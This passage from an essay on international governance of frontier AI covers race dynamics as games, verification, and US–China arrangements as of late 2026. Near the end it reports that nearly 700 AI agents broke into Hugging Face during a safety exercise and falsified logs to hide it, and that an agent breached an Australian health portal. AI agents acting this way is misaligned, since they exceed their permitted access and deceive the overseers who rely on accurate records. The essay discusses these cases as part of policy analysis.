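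A more basic weakness of the comparison is that two cases cannot show which of their differences mattered most. Magraw (2008) replied to Sunstein that climate change results from a much broader set of activities than ozone depletion does, and takes a much wider range of measures to address. CFCs had a few large producers, while almost every part of an economy emits greenhouse gases. The two treaties therefore differ in cost and in how many people must act, as well as in several design features. Orszag and Dinan (2008) help to separate the effects of design from those of the problem itself. They agreed that a global system of economic incentives would have made cuts cheaper, but thought it much less likely to change which countries would benefit. Better design could therefore have removed only part of the American objection to Kyoto.

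### An order for the questions

It makes sense to start with the questions that can rule out several causes at once. The question about design comes late because its answer depends on what the states wanted.

1. **Did the regime fail?** Compare the result with an estimate of what would have happened without the regime and with what states could have achieved. If the regime came close to the best feasible result, there is no failure to explain.
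2. **When did it fail?** If the regime worked for some years, a condition that was the same throughout cannot explain the decline by itself.
3. **Was the problem malign?** Documents from before the talks rule this out if they show that the states that had to act expected to gain from acting alone.
4. **Was enforcement weak?** If members kept the rules and the problem still got worse, unpunished violations were not the cause. The analyst should then check whether fear of cheating had led negotiators to write weak rules.
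5. **Did the regime lack a leader?** This drops out if a state or a small group was able and willing to bear the costs at the time of the failure.
6. **Did it lose legitimacy?** If states stopped complying or paying before confidence in the regime fell, the loss of confidence did not start the decline, though it may have made it worse.
7. **Did a narrow interest capture it?** Capture is ruled out if the policy never moved away from its public purpose, or if the shift was complete before the interest group tried to influence it.
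8. **Was the design poor?** Records of the talks can rule this out by showing that the same states would have rejected every better design.
9. **How do the remaining causes fit together?** For each one, ask whether removing it alone would have saved the regime. If removing any one of them would have been enough, they did their damage only in combination. If the regime could have survived only without all of them, the failure was overdetermined, and fixing one cause would not have prevented it.

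## What kind of governance problem is frontier AI?

Analysts can judge how hard a problem is before states build a regime for it. For frontier AI, that judgment depends on which problem an agreement would address. It could set a common format for safety tests, keep dangerous models away from criminals, slow the race to build more capable systems, or share the profits.

### Four problems under one name

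| Problem | Type | How cooperation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards and incident reporting | Coordination | States adopt incompatible rules |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from malicious users | Weakest contributor | One careless developer lets them out |
| Racing between states and between firms | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken | Developers cut safeguards to get ahead |
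| Dividing the benefits | Distribution | States that expect a poor share stay out |

Standards are the easiest of these. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares incompatible rules to two internets running in parallel. A common standard would need little policing, so professional bodies could do much of the work. Incident reporting only partly fits this description. Agreeing on a reporting form is a coordination problem, but an honest report can embarrass a company and teach its competitors something, so each company would rather read the others' reports than file its own.

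Preventing misuse is closer to eradicating a disease, because success depends most on the least careful participant. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at a small American drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours, many predicted to be far deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Models are software, so thieves can copy them. Suppose ten developers each have a model that could help someone make chemical weapons. Each year, thieves have a 1 per cent chance of stealing the model from each of nine careful developers and a 20 per cent chance of stealing it from the tenth. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 27 per cent. Perfect security at the nine would lower this only to 20 per cent, but bringing the tenth up to the others' standard would lower it to 10 per cent.

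The comparison with disease is limited because no country gains by keeping polio, while a developer can save money on security or win users by releasing its model freely. So although some weak contributors need help, others need an incentive to change.

Dividing the benefits would cause disputes even if nobody cheated. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* describes an American plan for chip exports that sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the first unlimited access. India was in the second tier, and European Union members were split between tiers. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states and firms unsure of winning an AI race will favour rules that protect the losers, and may lose interest in such rules as they become more confident of winning. If so, an agreement to share the benefits will be easier to negotiate while the outcome is still in doubt.

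### How the race depends on beliefs about risk

A race for more capable AI is a prisoner's dilemma only under some beliefs about the danger, though *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI systems, treats such races as prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing, and a catastrophe would lower each state's payoff by 100. The probability of catastrophe is p if one state races and q if both do.

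| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 6, 6 | −100p, 10 − 100p |
| **A races** | 10 − 100p, −100p | 5 − 100q, 5 − 100q |

The next table gives one state's payoffs for four sets of beliefs.

| p | q | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 6 | 8 | −2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 8% | 6 | 5 | −5 | −3 | Stag hunt |
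| 2% | 10% | 6 | 8 | −2 | −5 | Chicken |
| 5% | 12% | 6 | 5 | −5 | −7 | Restraint is always better |

If the other state restrains itself, a state gains by racing only when p is below 4 per cent. If the other state races, a state gains by joining in only when doing so adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk. Which game the two states are playing depends on whether each of these conditions holds.

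These numbers are invented, and the example is simplified. Real races involve more than two states, as well as firms that governments only partly control. States can also restrain themselves partially, cheat in secret and change course later. In the example, the only harm to a state left behind is the risk of catastrophe, but supporters of racing mostly fear domination by the winner. If being left behind lowered a state's payoff by another 5, restraining alone in the third row would yield −7. This is worse than the −5 from a mutual race, so the game would change from chicken to a prisoner's dilemma.

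The two states may also hold different beliefs, and one optimistic state is enough to start a race that the other considers disastrous. Suppose A believes the figures in the first row and B those in the second. A races whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but since A is racing, B does better to race too.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows that it also matters whether the risks are linked. He considers two parties deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems. Each party gains 1 from starting, and each process does expected damage r to both. If the damage adds up, r = 0.25 makes a race good for both, r = 0.75 gives a prisoner's dilemma, and at r = 1.5 neither would start whatever the other did. If instead the processes are either all disastrous or all safe, a second one adds no risk, and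 r = 1.5 gives a stag hunt. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. He also suggests that developers may expect one another to press ahead mainly out of habit, because this was much less dangerous with earlier systems.

An AI race can be a dilemma overall even if no single round looks like one. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop AI unsafely get 2 each per round, while two who both develop it safely get 1. But the risk of disaster builds up over the race. If both play safe throughout, the race is worth 59 to each player, and if both play unsafe, it is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual racing is therefore worse for both players only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent.

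*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap in capability between the two states. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the severity of the catastrophe varies. When states think the catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause, and when they think it would be mild, both race. In between, there can be a stag hunt, or the leading state may pause while the one behind sees a chance to overtake it. A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain. The 15 per cent is a loose estimate based on surveys of AI researchers, 38 to 51 per cent of whom gave outcomes this severe at least a 10 per cent chance. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything), but the model produces races as well as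 pauses.

### Is the race a lasting prisoner's dilemma?

The case for racing usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the best humans at every cognitive task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the four assumptions behind it: AGI is feasible soon, it will let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and rivals are racing or soon will be. They illustrate this view with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back.

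They reject the conclusion because racing raises the risk of losing control of AI and of a preventive war, the winner may be unable to dominate anyone, and a state's own choice affects whether its rivals race. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but this doesn't undermine their case, because the same is true in a stag hunt.

*Why AGI is not like climate change*, a 2025 essay, argues that fishing and climate change start as prisoner's dilemmas but become stag hunts. Overfishing shrinks the catch that a cheat can take, states can retaliate in later seasons, and everyone can see the damage. The essay argues that with AI the dilemma could be permanent, because a lead may grow with time, the first to succeed may win for good, and outsiders can't easily see how safe a rival's systems are.

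The contrast with climate change is overstated. However bad warming becomes, each country still benefits from emissions cuts that others make, so accumulated damage doesn't by itself end free riding. The essay also grants that if racing makes developers likely to lose control of what they build, the AI race becomes more like a stag hunt. The dilemma therefore lasts only while both sides believe they could win safely.

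Dasdan (2025) is more pessimistic still. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control on eight points, including verification, the cost of entry and the availability of substitutes, and rates AI as harder on all of them. But its diagnosis holds only if racing is the better choice whatever others do, which is what the two sides dispute. Its main evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both armies went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Countries already fighting each other have much less reason for restraint than rivals at peace, so the example is weak evidence about a race between the United States and China.

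Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They start from the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals might attack to stop the project, a system that escaped control would threaten the state that built it, and the few people controlling the system could overthrow their own government. A well-informed state that puts survival first would therefore race only if it expected others to.

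They infer that even very imperfect verification could be enough, because mutual restraint is worth so much more than a race. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. (Their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, which does not fit their description of a trust dilemma.) With these numbers, a state should restrain itself if it thinks there is at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. In the stag hunt with risks of 5 and 8 per cent, it would need to be 67 per cent sure. Loose verification may therefore be enough for some stag-hunt payoffs but not others, and nobody can measure the real ones.

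Others put more weight on the small number of states and companies able to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running one, so fewer organisations can build such models than use them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Small groups cooperate more easily, but this concentration may not last if China learns to make advanced chips by itself.

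Emery-Xu and colleagues do not think concentration makes the problem easy. They distinguish three temptations for a state or company: free-riding on the restraint of others, secretly exceeding a limit on computing power, and reducing safeguards to move faster. They consider competition for military and economic power more likely than a simple coordination problem, so they expect norms to need backing from rewards and penalties. They also find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

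### Why governments hesitate

The payoff tables treat each state as one player that controls its own AI industry, but in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford researchers counted in 2022. He adds that most governments worry more about overregulating than underregulating, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. The same competitive pressure holds back rules on pollution.

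Timing makes the problem worse, because governments could control a new technology easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, control is slow and difficult. Chesterman concludes that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and that those most interested in regulation have the least leverage. If he is right, the laggards hold more power, and an agreement would require pressuring them or changing what they want. He wrote while the European Union's AI law was still a draft, but his argument about competition doesn't depend on that.

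Leicht objects to treating international AI governance as a coordination problem, in which an agreement that would satisfy everyone exists and experts need only find it. In his account, the United States needs little from other countries because it can regulate its own companies. The United States and China both guard their leading models too closely to let outsiders check them, and most other governments pay too little attention to AI to bargain well. Their views will also change during any long negotiation. The EU's AI law, for example, began as technical market regulation and almost failed when political leaders noticed how much AI mattered.

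Leicht therefore expects narrow agreements after a crisis, and wants experts to have short, workable proposals ready. He cites the naval treaty of 1922, which came only when Britain could no longer afford the arms race, and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. Better monitoring will not produce an agreement if there are no terms yet that the main states would accept. But Leicht's account of American interests describes one period, and by his own reasoning a government's priorities can change quickly. Waiting for a crisis also works only if the first serious accident is small enough to recover from.

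### Can states tell military AI from civilian AI?

Even states that want an agreement must be able to verify compliance. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two features of a technology determine how hard this is. One is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, states need closer inspection to catch cheating. The other is how far the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If it is used throughout both, inspectors will see secrets unrelated to the agreement. Their argument builds on Coe and Vaynman's account of inspections that threaten security.

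They classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms.

| | Few uses | Widespread uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects | Warships: agreements that limit inspections or do without them |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and recent drones: a "dead zone" |

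A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on missiles, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. By the early 1970s, its missiles were in silos and its space rockets had become larger and different from the missiles. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides reached agreements. Satellites moved in the opposite direction. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Biotechnology is also in the dead zone. States have banned biological weapons, but the treaty has serious verification problems.

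AI in general seems to belong in the dead zone too, since the same model can write software for a bank or an army. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, whereas AI has no obvious equivalent. Checking an AI agreement might require access to code, chips or models. However, Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as electricity, so applying their theory to general-purpose AI extends it beyond the cases they tested.

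Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but they think a ban on superintelligence projects could. Their reasons are that such a project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and that no economy depends yet on a system that hasn't been built. However, a data centre's size shows how much computing it could do but not what the computing is for. A limit on all large training runs, civilian and military, would avoid this difficulty, since inspectors would only have to measure the amount of computing. AI would then be more like nuclear technology, where inspections are intrusive but tolerable. The limit would mean giving up the civilian benefits of larger models, and Katzke and Futerman warn that it would be harder to police if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing.

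### How malign, and how uncertain?

The race is fairly malign by the indicators suggested earlier for environmental problems. A state that holds back bears the whole loss itself but shares the extra safety with everyone, and it has no good substitute for the most capable models. The race is milder than river pollution in one respect, because the states that would have to act could also be victims. If they believe the risk is high enough, restraint is in their own interest. Standards are a mostly benign problem. Dividing the benefits may be the most malign of the four problems, since the states that hold most of the benefits would gain least from sharing them.

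Uncertainty is very high, even among people who worry about the same dangers. In October 2026, Conitzer attended a meeting held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, where one group had to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others' conditions ranged from repairing weaknesses in cybersecurity to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks some of them were picturing a stronger version of today's AI, some AI that runs factories and robots, and some AI whose reasoning no human could follow. This was one small group of mostly sceptical people, so governments probably disagree more widely.

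Experts also disagree about pace. Conitzer quotes a 2026 post by the AI company Anthropic, which expects ordinary bottlenecks, such as the years it takes to learn a drug's long-term effects, to set the speed of change for most people. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

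Environmental regimes did worst on problems that were both malign and poorly understood. But uncertainty can also favor restraint. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because a state might race and win nothing.

Better knowledge would not necessarily help either. Evidence about acid rain removed an excuse for inaction, whereas research on AI could show that the danger is smaller than states feared. Suppose two states are restraining themselves because they believe the risks are 5 and 8 per cent, and new research convinces them that they are really 2 and 4 per cent. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, both states start to race, and each one's expected payoff falls from 6 to 1. Evidence of greater danger could make restraint possible again, but only if both states believed it.

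## How far do past failures count against an agreement on AI?

Because so many earlier agreements have failed, sceptics doubt that two states in an AI race could keep an agreement to restrain it, even if both believed the race was dangerous.

1. Most past agreements comparable to one on AI have failed.
2. They failed for identifiable reasons, such as cheating that nobody could detect or punish.
3. The same causes are present in AI and are at least as strong.
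4. An agreement on AI will therefore probably fail.

Some sceptics add that governments should not even try to negotiate. A high chance of failure supports that conclusion only if failing would bring a large loss. Suppose an agreement would be worth 100 to a state if it worked, has a 10 per cent chance of working, and takes effort equivalent to a loss of 4 to negotiate. The expected gain from trying is then 6. But if failure meant that the state kept its promises while its rival cheated, and it lost a further 15 as a result, trying would bring an expected loss of 7.5.

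### Which past agreements are comparable?

The broadest evidence for the first premise is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues of 224 studies. It found that trade and finance treaties were the main exception, and that enforcement was the only design choice with the potential to improve results. The finding on enforcement is uncertain because states choose which treaties include it, and those treaties may differ in other ways that affect their results.

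The average failure rate across all treaties is a poor forecast for any one of them. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, about 20 per cent of organisations dissolved, lapsed or expired. In the Oslo-Seattle data, 65 per cent of the environmental cases played no significant role in solving their problem. Arms control has a worse record still for military technologies that are widely used and hard to tell from civilian ones. A sceptic can reasonably judge a treaty limiting military AI by that last record, but it is the wrong comparison for a hotline.

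A hotline on AI incidents is closer to the agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026) reports that officers met again that November to review the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. The agreement has survived a long rivalry, but the talks stopped when a collision would have been most dangerous. China cancelled them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024.

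### Are failures easier to remember?

People can overestimate how often international agreements fail if they hear more about the failures than the successes. Many know that the League of Nations failed to stop Italy, but few people outside the field could name the organisation that coordinates international post. Suppose 60 of 100 agreements worked and 40 failed, and that people hear about 90 per cent of the failures but only 30 per cent of the successes. They will know of 36 failures and 18 successes, and think that two-thirds of agreements fail when only 40 per cent do.

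The record also makes agreements look more successful than they are, because talks that collapsed before anyone signed are easily forgotten and some successes only required what states would have done anyway. It is unclear which distortion is larger, so it is more useful to ask what caused each failure and whether the same cause applies to AI.

| Failure | Main obstacle | Is it present in AI? |
|---|---|---|
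| League sanctions on Italy, 1935–36 | The League left oil out because an outsider could have replaced it, and the states able to enforce an embargo feared war | Partly. Few countries supply advanced chips, but punishing a great power is still dangerous |
| Inspections in Iraq before 1991 | Inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared | Yes. Software is easy to hide, and a developer can rent computers abroad |
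| Kyoto Protocol | The largest emitters stayed out or had no limits | Less so. Two countries do most of the leading work |
| Talks on anti-satellite weapons, 1978–79 | The same spacecraft could repair a satellite or sabotage it | Yes for AI in general, less so for a limit on all large training runs |
| Basel II bank rules | Banks knew as much as their regulators, or more | Yes |

The third premise is therefore strong on secrecy and expertise but weak on the number of countries involved. *Bessent* (Frudd 2026) reports that President Trump described the United States as first in AI and China as second, and suggested that no other country was close. An agreement between two countries ends if either leaves, which removes the usual temptation to free ride. But no third country would be strong enough to punish a violation.

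### What exists at the end of 2026

States have already created several arrangements on AI. None of them limits how capable a system may become.

| Arrangement | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The two governments | Exchange views and warnings |
| UN scientific panel on AI (set up in 2025) | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Publish an annual assessment, on non-military AI only |
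| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (set up in 2025) | Open to all UN members, with companies and civil society taking part | Discuss policy, without making binding rules |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (signed in July 2026) | 29 founding states, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan | Promote cooperation and global governance |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (opened in September 2024) | Signatories include the European Union, Britain and the United States | Bind parties to protect human rights and report on how they do so |

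The Council of Europe convention is the only one of these with detailed legal obligations, but it does not cover national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and excludes most research on unreleased systems. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. The Chinese-led organisation has broader aims. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), its founding agreement is meant to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but Xinhua's summary lists no power to inspect or penalise anyone.

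The US–China dialogue matters most for frontier AI because it includes the two leading countries. It grew out of trade talks, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place during a trade meeting in the United States in September. Days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments each announced the incident channel. Their wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differs mainly in the name of the technology, which the White House calls "super intelligence" at Trump's wish.

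Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

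Both governments had promised another round by the end of November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as 27 November. By 4 December there was no public report that the round had taken place or produced anything.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account called for keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according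 to a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. That report also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Until the two governments settle that, neither could show that the other had broken the promise.

### Enforcement when the technology moves fast

In Fearon's model, an agreement lasts only if states notice cheating soon enough. When progress is faster, the same delay in detection gives the cheater a larger lead. If a state cheats for a year while an equally capable rival stands still, it ends up with twice the rival's capabilities if capabilities double every year, and eight times if they double every four months.

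An expected decisive advantage instead makes future cooperation worth less to both states. If they think there is roughly a 20 per cent chance each year that one of them will win the race for good and make the agreement worthless, the effect is much like adding 0.20 to their discount rate, because they may never receive the later benefits. The table applies both changes to the earlier example, in which the worse-off state gets 0.3 a year under the agreement and loses 0.25 a year without it.

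| | Cheating gains 2 a year | Cheating gains 8 a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Discount rate 0.10** | 2.8 years | 8 months |
| **Discount rate 0.30** | 11 months | 3 months |

(Each cell shows the longest detection lag the agreement can survive. The values are illustrative.)

A lag of two years would be tolerable in the first cell but ruinous in the others. But the same belief in a decisive winner would speed up bargaining, as long as the states still thought they could enforce the result. At a discount rate of 0.30, the expected standoff over terms in Fearon's example falls from 3.6 years to 1.2. States competing over AI might therefore agree on terms sooner than the Cold War powers did and then find the agreement harder to keep.

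Trump seems to hold this belief. Frudd quotes him telling reporters after Shenzhen, "Whoever wins SI wins". But his government still licenses sales to China of the H200, a second-tier chip made by the American company Nvidia, which it would be unlikely to do if it were certain that the race would have one permanent winner.

### Who would lead?

The United States is best placed to lead on AI, but it refuses to slow development, much as it refused to stabilise the world economy in Kindleberger's account of the 1930s. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would "stifle" the technology. He has also told Fox News that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These statements are compatible if Washington will accept safety rules as long as it keeps its lead. That condition would rule out most agreements to slow the race.

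China has done more to build institutions. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and within a year had a signed agreement to establish it, with headquarters in Shanghai. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. In Young's terms, this is mainly structural leadership, because China is using its resources to win support. Chinese leadership can't substitute for American participation, because a body in Shanghai can't bind American developers. China also hasn't offered to slow its own AI development in return.

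### Who is left out?

The arrangements with the most members have the least influence over the leading developers. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the launch of the Chinese-led organisation that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The UN dialogue comes closest to giving every nation a seat but cannot make binding rules, while the US–China channel leaves out every other country.

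That exclusion already matters outside the two countries. According to another VOA report, the Australian government says an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) made by the American company OpenAI breached one of the government's health data portals. Australia has no part in the US–China channel and would have to rely on Washington for a warning.

None of this shows that losing legitimacy has damaged these arrangements, which are too new to have lost much of it. If exclusion does become a cause of failure, we would expect excluded states to reject even standards that would benefit them, and to accept them once they get a say.

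### Have AI companies captured the rules?

The best-documented case concerns the European Union's AI law. In 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a document, published by *Time* magazine in 2023, arguing that GPT-3, its general-purpose language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The high-risk label would have brought strict duties, and the final law did not apply it to general-purpose models.

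Carpenter and Moss's standard requires more evidence than this. The document shows what OpenAI wanted, and the law gave it part of that. But other large companies lobbied for the same thing, and officials had a legitimate reason to agree, because most uses of a general-purpose model are harmless. The law also created separate duties for these models, with extra testing for the most capable. So it is hard to show either that OpenAI caused the change or that the change harmed the public.

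In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models. France had a promising AI company, Mistral. One of its early advisers was a former French digital minister, so the company clearly had access to the government. But the lobbying did not remove the binding duties from the law.

Export controls are a harder case. Nvidia lobbied to sell advanced chips to China, and in December 2025 Trump allowed it to sell the H200 there in exchange for a share of the revenue. That looks like a concession to one company, although the government also had its own reasons, including money and better relations with Beijing. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reports. The policy has therefore not moved steadily in Nvidia's favour, as capture would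 require.

The evidence so far shows lobbying and access but not capture. The US–China channel could be more vulnerable because its rules are still unwritten. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Companies know far more than officials about what goes wrong in their laboratories. If companies help set the threshold, analysts should first record what officials want, so that any later shift can be detected.

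### An atomic agency for AI?

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most capable AI projects would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems and require audits. Governments founded the agency in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that states do not divert it to weapons.

Its basic bargain, in which states accept inspections in return for help with the civilian technology, could carry over to AI. The countries that lead in AI could offer chips or access to models to states that accept inspections. A permanent staff of technical inspectors would also be useful, especially to governments with few experts of their own.

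The nuclear practice of counting material would work only partly for AI. Nuclear inspectors aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month. Inspectors could count advanced chips in a similar way, because few companies make them and large numbers are hard to hide. But knowing where a chip is does not show who is using it, because chips can be rented remotely, a practice the United States has restricted. A trained model is even harder to track, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

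The larger difference is who gets inspected. The atomic agency mainly checks states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer, and the agency has never limited their arsenals. An agency for frontier AI would have to begin with the leading powers. Each would worry that inspectors might learn its military or commercial secrets. If the agency reported violations to the UN Security Council, as the atomic agency does, the United States and China could each veto any penalty.

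There is also less time to develop an agreement on AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency took 40 years to obtain its model agreement for broader inspections, and did so only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The analogy is therefore useful for designing a system to count chips or to help countries that agree not to build the most dangerous models, but it offers little guidance on restraining the two states that are racing.

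### What could change the structure?

The best reply to the sceptics is that past failures happened under conditions that can change. An accident could make restraint more attractive, better technology could make cheating easier to detect, and narrower aims could avoid the obstacles.

History gives some support to the first possibility. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl nuclear accident for more than two days, until after Swedish monitors had picked up the fallout. Five months later states adopted a convention requiring early notification of such accidents.

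Something similar may have happened in 2026. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The US–China channel followed within months. The timing is consistent with a link, but the two governments were already negotiating over trade and may have wanted an easy agreement to announce.

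Accidents can also strengthen the case for racing. Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. An AI incident may also be easier to conceal, as with the falsified logs, than Chernobyl was, because radiation reached Sweden whether or not Moscow admitted the accident. A government that expects an AI incident to stay hidden has less reason to report it.

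The evidence on verification technology is mostly theoretical. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips periodically store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check a sample of chips and ask the developer to account for the work each had done. This could detect a large secret training run without inspectors watching everything a company does. But parts of the method still required research, and a state would need confidence that inspectors had found all the relevant chips. The scheme also needs the cooperation of the state being inspected, whereas satellites changed arms control because they already worked and no state could keep them out.

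The evidence best supports narrower aims, because the 1963 hotline, the Chernobyl convention and the maritime talks all survived despite rivalry. In a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which is a slightly more ambitious step. Each state could apply such requirements to its own companies, so the agreement would be of some use even without foreign inspectors.

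A narrow agreement risks requiring only what its parties would do anyway. The generals in both countries may already oppose letting AI start a major operation without them, in which case the Shenzhen understanding would change little even if both sides kept it. The incident channel could do more, because a government would sometimes have to share embarrassing news that it would otherwise keep to itself.

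The channel's ties to the trade talks are a weakness. World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政* reports that on 1 December the Chinese commerce ministry complained that American measures, including the limits on renting computing power abroad, departed from what the two leaders had agreed. If Beijing responds to the next dispute by suspending talks, as it did with the maritime meetings in 2022, the channel could close just when it is needed. Triolo suggests that technical staff run it, perhaps from the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. That would reduce the risk, but either leader could still order the staff not to answer.
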